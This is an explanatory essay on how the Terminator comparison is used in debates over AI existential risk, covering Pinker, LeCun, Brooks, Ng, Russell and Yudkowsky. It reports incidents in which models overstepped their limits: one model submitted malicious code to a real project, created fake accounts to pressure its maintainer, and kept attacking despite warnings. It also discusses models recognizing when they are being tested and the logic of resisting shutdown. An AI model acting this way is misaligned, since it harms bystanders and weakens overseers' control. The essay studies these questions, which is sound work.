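# The Terminator Comparison as a Dismissal of AI Existential Risk

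## What the films show and what the risk argument says

*The Terminator* is a 1984 science fiction film in which Skynet, a military computer system, starts a nuclear war against humanity. In public arguments about artificial intelligence, some people use the title as shorthand to explain a warning about AI, and others use it to dismiss one. The warning is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Proponents of the risk argument hold that advanced AI poses a serious risk of this kind. Skeptics hold that the risk is negligible or too remote to work on, or that the idea is confused, though many of them worry about other harms from AI.

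A skeptic who answers a warning with "this is Terminator" can mean different things. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun mean roughly that the fear projects human drives, such as the wish to dominate, onto machines (the projection argument). The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng put more weight on timing, arguing that dangerous AI is so far off that work on it now is wasted. In politics, people who use the label often mean that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is causing now (the distraction argument). Sometimes the speaker means only that the idea comes from the movies.

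The complaint about the movies is weak by itself, because where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. *Many important technologies start out as science fiction before becoming real*, a post for people who work on AI safety, suggests that they memorize a list of such technologies. John Brunner's fiction, for instance, anticipated the computer worm. But science fiction also imagined space pirates who navigate by slide rule, so a list of correct predictions does not show that the next one will come true.

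The complaint has some merit as a point about psychology. A person who has watched Skynet launch its missiles can easily picture the event, and people tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily picture. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, an April 2022 piece in the newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes a BBC article that compares the films' effect on opinions about AI to the effect of *Jaws* on opinions about sharks. Anyone whose worry rests on the film has reason to discount it, and whether any worry remains depends on an argument that doesn't rely on the film.

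### The argument without the films

Risk proponents start from the claim that AI may become more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he asked listeners to imagine an AI so much better than people at almost everything that humans would contribute about as much to its economy as chimpanzees contribute to ours.

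Such an AI may also have goals that do not match ours. This part of the argument depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. People would get very good at making paperclips, and they would keep growing food and doing research because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well as the civilization that makes them for pay. Paperclips stand for whatever worthless thing an AI might end up pursuing if its developers failed to give it the goal they intended, not for something he expects anyone to request.

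The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not show that a real training process would produce a mismatched goal. To show that, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that current methods cannot reliably put a chosen goal into a powerful AI and keep it there. He thinks the problem is difficult but not impossible. In 2018, he worried that a careless version of the technology might be ready two years before a careful one.

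The remaining step is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. An AI cannot finish any task after someone has turned it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that only has to fetch coffee. Deception can follow in the same way, because people give more resources to an AI they believe to be friendly. Yudkowsky compares the AI to a conman who deceives people for money and takes no pleasure in their false beliefs.

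No step in this argument requires consciousness, anger or a robot body, but every step is open to dispute. A skeptic can accept the orthogonality thesis but doubt that ordinary training leads to strange goals, or that a future system would pursue any goal hard enough to fight for it.

### Skynet and HAL

The films come closer to this argument than their reputation suggests. *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future explains that the new defense network "saw all people as a threat" and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2*'s account, the government hands strategic defense over to Skynet, which learns quickly and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia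 because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills for a similar reason. The crew discuss shutting HAL down, which HAL sees as a danger to the ship's mission. Neither plot requires the machine to hate humanity. skluug suggests that people who complain about hateful machines in *The Terminator* may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where the machines' spokesman calls humanity a plague.

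But skluug's reading has a gap. HAL has a mission that shutdown would interfere with, which is almost exactly instrumental convergence. Skynet wants to survive, but the lines about it don't make clear what for. Yglesias supposes that Skynet had instructions to eliminate threats and came to count all people as threats, which is a reasonable guess about the script. A viewer could as easily conclude that Skynet has an animal's instinct for self-preservation, and a skeptic who makes the projection argument would object to attributing that instinct to a machine.

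Most of what happens on screen has no counterpart in the risk argument. Nobody expects time travel, and the humanoid assassin is there because the plot needs someone to chase the heroine. The war in the film is also close enough for people to win. According to the plot summary in the Computer History Museum's *Sci-Fi In the Movies*, Skynet is losing by 2029 and sends its cyborg back to 1984 just before it is destroyed. Risk proponents who expect AI to be far more capable than humans do not expect a long war with a resistance. As skluug notes, this makes their forecast worse than the film, whose story depends on humans having a chance.

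### Whether to disown the comparison

Prominent risk proponents have mostly rejected the comparison. In the MIRI conversation, Harris called the Terminator scenario a "cartoon fear" and a straw man, and Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Neither of them thinks machines will turn malicious for no reason. Yglesias asked Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, about *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, and her objection was more practical. She said films about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of those films when they hear about the risk will find it ridiculous.

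They are right that their own argument does not involve malice, but they are wrong about the film. skluug argued that the honest answer to Yglesias was yes, because people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are asking whether machines might exterminate humanity, not about time travel. A speaker who denies the resemblance and then describes machines killing everyone leaves the audience wondering what they misunderstood. skluug's essay called such denials "fundamentally dishonest". skluug later took that back as too idealistic, granting that whether one thing is "like" another is very much a matter of opinion and that a short pitch leaves little room for explanation.

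Yglesias agreed with skluug, provided that speakers refer to Skynet and not the androids. He also drew a political lesson from the third film, in which destroying one research program only delays Skynet. Because rival militaries are competing, blowing up a laboratory or banning the research in one country does not remove the danger.

There are better reasons than embarrassment to avoid the Terminator comparison. A picture of an android suggests that the danger comes from robot bodies, so a listener may conclude that we are safe as long as nobody builds armed robots. The films also show people beating machines in gunfights, which suggests that we could fight back. And an engineer or official who has only a few minutes to listen may decide that the speaker got the whole worry from a movie.

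Neither skluug nor Yglesias offers data on how audiences react, and both say they are unsure how much public awareness matters. Advocates' choice of audience has shifted since they wrote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety advocates were turning to online video after a decade in which their donors concentrated on elite institutions. One episode of the YouTube series *SciShow*, sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI, drew 1.8 million views. Fear of looking silly matters more with officials and engineers than with a mass audience that already knows the film. For a mass audience, skluug's advice seems the better choice, though no one has tested it.

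### Fictional evidence and the Sable story

Yudkowsky has a more general objection to the films, which would hold even if they had Skynet's motives right. He argues that treating events in a story as if they showed what will happen is an error, which he calls generalizing from fictional evidence. Storytellers choose what is fun to watch. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a movie about humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would make a dull movie.

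A storyteller has to commit to one version of every event, while a forecaster can put 30% on one outcome and 20% on another, or admit to not knowing. The finished plot is therefore a long string of specific claims. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped most of the work of forecasting, which is finding a reason to consider that possibility ahead of countless others.

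Believers make this mistake when they cite the nuclear war in *The Terminator* as if it were a real precedent, and scoffers make it when they assume that refuting the film refutes the risk. Android armies may well be absurd, but that has no bearing on whether a capable AI would resist shutdown. Yudkowsky thinks the film is harmful even as a starting point, because it turns the discussion to who would win a war between humans and machines. skluug disagrees and regards the film as a sound frame of reference that the audience already has.

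Critics have since accused Yudkowsky of relying on fiction himself. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), its central claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional company, Galvanic, and its AI, Sable. The plot runs from a large set of math problems to a global pandemic in several waves. AI in Context made a 40-minute video version. In its notes on the changes, it points out that Sable has some abilities the strongest models of the time lacked, such as reasoning in raw numerical vectors.

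The sharpest attack came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate ordinary labor, and they open by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. In the chapter they criticize, which is meant to explain why AIs will end up with the wrong goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about another imaginary AI, but find almost no empirical research.

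Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about current AI systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day, they write, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They argue that if good behavior never counts as evidence of good motives, then a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be a poisoner. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI blackmail, cheating and flattery in an online appendix, but Barnett and colleagues consider these poor evidence for alien goals because such cases are rare and all too human.

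Yudkowsky and Soares explain their choice of the Sable scenario on the book's website, under *Why did you pick this setup?* They picked it because it was "plausible and easy to write". They say that every detail is a chance to be wrong, and that the story is there to tie together the abstract arguments in the first part of the book, which "ultimately carry the case". They stand by the ending more firmly, and the site's index of questions describes it as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible".

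This answers part of the charge, but not the demand for evidence. The first part of the book remains if Sable is removed, and even an exasperated review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, found three explicit premises, each argued at length, though it complained that the book proves less than it states. S.K., a reader on the forum LessWrong who went through the Mechanize essay point by point, tried to supply the evidence. S.K. cites the spiral-obsessed persona that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed as an example of a drive that is not human at all. S.K. also argues that no existing model could survive a takeover attempt, so we can learn little from the absence of attempts. That may be correct, but it does not answer Barnett and colleagues' complaint that no observation made today could count against the theory.

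The website's defense of storytelling is also hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky wrote about fiction. He and Soares explain that the danger feels more real to some people when they vividly imagine one path to ruin, which is the effect he had warned against. They add that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing still, because they would show how many paths end the same way. But a hundred stories by writers who expect ruin would mainly reflect their expectations.

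The risk argument needs a reason to think that a capable AI must come to want things, and no story could supply one. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book it reviews never establishes this, and that orthogonality and instrumental convergence apply only to systems that want things. When reposting the piece, the reviewer added a contrary result from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and mentioned that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When good grades led to punishment instead, the figure fell to 3%. This is some evidence that models steer toward outcomes, although sparing somebody else is very different from Skynet defending itself.

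## Pinker, LeCun and Zador: do machines need a drive to dominate?

Pinker (2015) set out the projection argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short essay answering the website Edge's question of what to think about machines that think. He called fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy" and wrote that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that some people want to depose their masters or conquer the world because natural selection shaped human brains, and that machines have no such history. He found it telling that people who predict doom rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

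Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." An engineer who builds a very capable machine therefore has no reason to expect it to develop ambition on its own. Engineers also routinely add safeguards. The makers of table saws and food processors did this with common sense and no new moral philosophy, and Pinker expected AI developers to do the same. He thought progress was slow enough to give them plenty of time to learn from mistakes.

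Risk proponents agree with Pinker about goals, and his premise is close to the orthogonality thesis. He soundly infers from it that a smart machine need not want power, and Yudkowsky, just as soundly, that it need not want anything we would value. They disagree about means, specifically whether instrumental convergence would make even a machine with a harmless final goal dangerous. Pinker asks why an AI would want to disable its safeguards, but his answer covers only final goals. He does consider a system so good at one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it disregards human safety. He replies that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. That is a claim about engineering, not psychology, so his case depends more on his comparison with table saws than on his point about alpha males.

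Four years later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter of a 2019 book, Pinker addressed the version of the fear that involves no malice. He considers a machine that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an omnipotent AI but "so idiotic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but is "so imbecilic" that it misunderstands a simple request. Intelligence, he writes, consists of the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so this ability is not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and on this view a system that pursued one goal regardless of the consequences would be stupid.

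This is a good objection to comparing AI with the genie of folklore, who grants a wish literally because he cannot tell what the wisher meant. A capable AI could tell. But if goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker himself held in 2015, a machine can understand what people want without having the same goals, just as a burglar knows that the owner would object. However well a system balances its goals, it balances only the ones it has. If its training left out human safety or gave it too little weight, more intelligence would not correct that. Only Pinker's point about testing survives, and LeCun pressed it harder.

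Pinker also doubts that "superintelligence" means anything definite. He describes intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets", each suited to some problems, and not a potion that an agent can have in unlimited amounts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated this with him in June 2022 and published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). According to *Einstein-Years* (2022), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, Aaronson's example was a program that only simulates Einstein's brain. The program would have only human gadgets, but a computer might run it much faster than the original, or run many copies at once, and few physicists would then hesitate to say that it outclassed them. The example answers the charge of vagueness but not the charge of stupidity, since a simulated Einstein would presumably have Einstein's scruples.

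### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In September 2019 LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American, which filled in the biological argument that Pinker had only sketched. They argued that we associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because, among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals dominate others and so reproduce. But intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, and it no more creates a desire to dominate than horns do. Natural selection wired the goal of survival into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

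LeCun and Zador cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. If we had descended from elephants, they suggest, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. They still expected people to turn AI into weapons, and thought World War III might involve armies of superintelligent robots, though under human command.

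The animals show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, though the Scientific American article concedes that male orangutans occasionally fight over females. The animals are weaker evidence about survival, because an orangutan with no interest in ruling other orangutans still wants to stay alive. Evolution gives animals a survival instinct, but a system that did not evolve may have another reason to preserve itself.

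### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several leading AI researchers joined an argument in the comments. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the thread. A commenter named Elliot Olds quickly replied that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible in the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from making money.

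Stuart Russell then offered a small proof using a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. In his example, the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best policy is to press the button. Russell stressed that the agent has no hatred, no desire for power and no survival instinct.

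Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that the human switches it off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. If it can disable the human with certainty and without losing any reward, it always delivers the coffee and gets 1. A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore disable the human, even though it gains only 0.01 by doing so.

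LeCun answered that nobody would build the robot this way, and that a sane designer would put "safeguard terms" in the objective. Suppose the designer adds a penalty, c, for disabling the human. Disabling the human then earns the robot 1 − c, which beats 0.99 only if c is below 0.01. Any larger penalty protects the human, and a designer who cares about people would make it enormous. LeCun is right that the repair is easy for a harm the designer has thought of.

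The penalty doesn't deter actions the designer has not thought of. If the robot can lock the door to the room with the off switch, it still earns 1.00, because the penalty covers only disabling the human. The designer can add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot might instead send the human on an errand or run a copy of itself on another computer. A more capable robot will find more ways around the penalties. A penalty also has to exceed p × R, where p is the chance of shutdown and R is the value of the task. A penalty of 1 is a hundred times what the coffee requires, but at the same 1% risk it fails for any task worth more than 100.

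### What LeCun and Zador replied

LeCun made four other replies in the Facebook debate. He argued that the robot has no interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can switch it off. He also said designers can include a way to add new terms to a machine's objective when unforeseen bad behavior appears, much as education and law shape people. Even a superintelligent machine, he added, has a body that people can attack, just as a virus can kill a person without being clever. Finally, he argued that a second machine built only to neutralize the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

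The reply about delivered coffee is correct for tasks that end, but the task of Olds's stock trader never does. The claim about specialized machines is a bold generalization that assumes the defending machine reliably does what its makers want, which is the point in dispute. The proposal to update objectives is the best of the four, but it faces a version of the original problem. A robot whose only objective is coffee would expect less coffee if someone rewrote that objective, so it has the same reason to prevent the rewriting as to prevent shutdown. Updating works if the designers keep the ability to do it, and LeCun thought they plainly would, because people can change a machine's firmware but not a person's.

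Zador disputed the claim that disabling the human is the robot's best plan. He argued that killing people is risky for any robot that is not omnipotent, because they may retaliate or build well-armed "protector robots". An omnipotent robot would have endless other options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that the plan is optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Russell was right about his model, but the risk Zador described can change the best plan. If an attack on the human fails more than 1% of the time, and failure means no coffee, the robot in the example does better to leave the human alone. This risk helps protect people from a weak machine, but the protection shrinks as the machine gets better at attacking.

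LeCun compared Russell's warning to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He wrote that this was true, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time, such as social media systems that select content to maximize clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point. He argued that Facebook's platform was not especially smart but was very powerful because it reached billions of people, and that its designers had given it the wrong objective.

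The example refutes the claim that only fools would make such a mistake. It also supports LeCun's view that such mistakes get corrected, because the company noticed and changed the objective. By the end, LeCun and Russell agreed that designers cannot predict every consequence of an objective and must be able to revise it. LeCun doubted that anyone would inadvertently build a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such," he wrote. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since many consider it a near-existential threat and nobody designed it. He proposed that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is uncertain about what people value has a reason to leave alone anything whose value is unclear to it.

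Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, moderated. He summarized the question as whether people can handle value misalignment, the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He guessed that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell was not, given the stakes. Bengio himself worried that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and people have less time to react. He agreed with LeCun that this was quite different from "the terminator scenarios" in the media. By 2026 he was among those deeply concerned about AI's risks.

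Alex Turner, a researcher who was trying that summer to prove a formal version of instrumental convergence, later criticized both sides for arguing without one. He thought they should have debated how likely it is, given what we know about the objectives a future system might have, that seeking power is the best policy or that training produces a system that seeks power. Russell's toy model shows that seeking power can be the best policy, but not how often it is. Zador said that the cases where killing everyone is optimal are vanishingly rare, but he gave no way to count them. Turner also thought LeCun concluded too much from orangutans, which are evidence that minds without a drive for power are possible, but not that the minds we build will lack one.

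The distinction between the best policy and the policy that training produces helps LeCun's case. He had objected in the thread that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained a system on an objective in advance, and it then carried out its task without using that objective, so it could not depart from its original behavior. If so, a mathematical fact about perfect maximizers might have little bearing on real machines. Settling this requires evidence from trained systems that act on their own, and some was available by 2026.

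### The agents of 2026

LeCun, who now heads the company AMI Labs, has not changed his mind. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported his reaction to a series of attacks by AI agents on outside computer systems. He was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to the incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He said they should have been in sandboxes (sealed test environments), but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

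This is a fair account of some of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

It fits less well with what happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*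 (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. The model did not escape a sandbox, because staff had deliberately allowed internet access, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. They had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules, although the model also misbehaved in runs without that fault.

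LeCun could fairly call this poor design as well, and UK AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. But restricting a model's access does not change what it attempts, and many useful agents need the internet to do their work.

His remark that the agents did what people asked is close to Russell's description of the danger. AISI concluded that the model acted as it did to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to. Pinker and LeCun were right that machines need not have an alpha-male psychology, and Russell was right that a machine can act against bystanders without one. The incident bears on only half of the coffee example, because it did not test whether a model resists being switched off.

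On October 12, in Seoul, LeCun said that AI taking over the world is only science fiction, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that AI advances gradually. Applying his 2019 safeguard argument to current technology, he added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

AISI's follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that last point. The researchers restarted the run from just before the model submitted its code, using simulated tools that could not reach the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample,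 though when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

A model can therefore give the safe answer and still take the dangerous action. This complicates Pinker's argument too, because he counted the ability to interpret people's intentions as part of intelligence, and Mythos 5 could interpret them when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check. They think the model was probably biased toward finishing its task, though they say this is hard to establish.

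They also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8%. When Mythos 5 did not try this, the most common explanation in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, and less often that the attack was wrong or out of bounds. Zador was counting on this kind of restraint, which lasts only as long as the obstacles do. The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results.

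Newer Anthropic models did far better. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, as LeCun would predict if developers correct bad behavior as it appears. But the newer models also recognized much more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognizing the test.

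## Brooks and Ng: is the danger too far away to matter?

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax. He considered it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", because nobody was close to building a machine that wanted anything. He noted that films had played out the fear for decades. In *2001*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, he wrote, a computer decides that it can't trust humans to run things and starts murdering them.

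Brooks thought people were confusing progress in one part of intelligence with progress in all of it. With deep learning, a machine could detect a cat in a picture without understanding what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders, and it had no goals. A malevolent AI would have to intend harm, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have hands or other tools that could beat ours.

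Brooks called the Roomba perhaps the most purposeful robot of the time. It comes out on schedule, avoids falling down stairs, and circles a dirty spot until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of people or houses.

Brooks thought faster computers would not close this gap. He pointed out that winged aircraft had flown for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch like a bird, mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. He thought each ability a malevolent AI would need was much harder to achieve, and would most likely take centuries. He wrote that if we are "spectacularly lucky", we will have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years.

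Brooks described the machines of 2014 accurately, but his claim about dates is weaker, and he cited evidence against it himself. That evidence is an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It found that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's, and that people tended to put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Brooks concluded that no one knows when human-level AI will arrive. If so, he did not know that it would take centuries, and someone who has no idea of the date should give some weight to early ones.

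### Hollywood scenarios

Brooks (2017) returned to the films in an essay on seven errors people make in predicting AI. In the error he calls "Hollywood scenarios", a writer drops one new machine into an otherwise unchanged world. A family in *Bicentennial Man* owns a walking, talking robot, but the father still reads a printed newspaper at breakfast. The detective in *Blade Runner* calls an almost perfect artificial human from a coin-operated pay phone. Brooks excuses *The Terminator* because its machine comes from the future and so needs no build-up.

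Brooks writes that real societies would face merely annoying machines first, then "really grumpy machines", then belligerent machines of lesser intelligence, all long before any evil superintelligence. People would adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way.

This is his best argument, because it doesn't depend on how far away the danger is. The UK AISI incident fits it fairly well, since a model misbehaved in public view without doing lasting harm and its developer's next models behaved better in tests. But gradual adjustment only works if people can see the faults in early machines and have time to fix them before the next generation arrives. People may miss the faults in a model that behaves well when it recognizes a test, and if development is fast enough, they won't have time to fix the faults they do find.

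Brooks expected AI to be deployed slowly, partly because equipment lasts so long. He had seen factory computers still running a version of Windows from 1990. He called the story of an AI that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips "a nutty fantasy", since people would be worrying about physical wiring for decades. His argument is persuasive for factories, but in the same passage he notes that web companies release new code almost hourly at nearly no cost, and an AI agent that does its damage through software would spread at that speed.

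Brooks also denied that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 magazine article adapted from his book, that understanding the problems would not give the program a reason to avoid them. The same reply answers Pinker's version of the point. Brooks answered people who want mathematical proof that AI is safe by pointing out that humans lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. That is a fair point about proofs, but horses never became better planners than their riders, as a superintelligent AI would be.

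### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the most quoted version of the distance argument in early 2015, while he was working for the Chinese search company Baidu. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison leaves open the possibility that the problem could become real. Ng imagined colonists dying of pollution hundreds of years from now, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI that turns evil might likewise be hundreds or thousands of years away. A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng didn't object to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

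Ng had technical reasons. Translation software like Baidu's was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it translated worse than people who had read a fraction as much, so he inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. In a written answer to the same question in *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from systems that learn from hand-labeled examples, which are in short supply. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabeled data but said nobody could predict when one would come. Modern language models learn mostly from unlabeled text.

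Russell answered that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take, as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy was the wrong one. It is persuasive partly because nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. Russell instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe, drink or eat there.

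The asteroid comparison shows that a distant problem cannot always wait. It is a weaker reply to Ng's remark about productive work. Engineers know roughly what an asteroid is and where it is going, but in 2015 nobody could say how a dangerous AI would work internally, so safety research might well have been useless. Ng's objection was reasonable then, but it stopped applying once researchers had capable agents to experiment on.

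Russell's other reply is an example from history. Russell (2019) writes in *Human Compatible* that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk, and conceived the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

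"Essentially solved" is too strong, because Szilard still needed an element that would sustain the reaction, and he did not demonstrate neutron-induced fission in uranium until March 1939. That was still less than six years after the world's leading authority had ruled the idea out. One example cannot show that AI would advance quickly, and experts have also dismissed many inventions that never came. But it weakens the inference from "I don't see a path" to "there is no path", and Ng's case relied heavily on not seeing one.

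Russell did not think superintelligence was close either. Overcoming Bias' review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, quotes his timeline of about eighty years, which he called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. He and Ng disagreed more about whether to prepare for superintelligence than about when it would arrive.

### How fast AI has advanced

In 2017 Brooks illustrated how far off AI research by machines was by writing that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That comparison is now obsolete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities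 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

This pace has surprised people who study it for a living. In January 2026, when the best model managed about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative because METR had put a newer model at about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). She also warned against taking that number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure is close to her January guess, but it does not confirm the guess because METR had changed to harder tasks in between.

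The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

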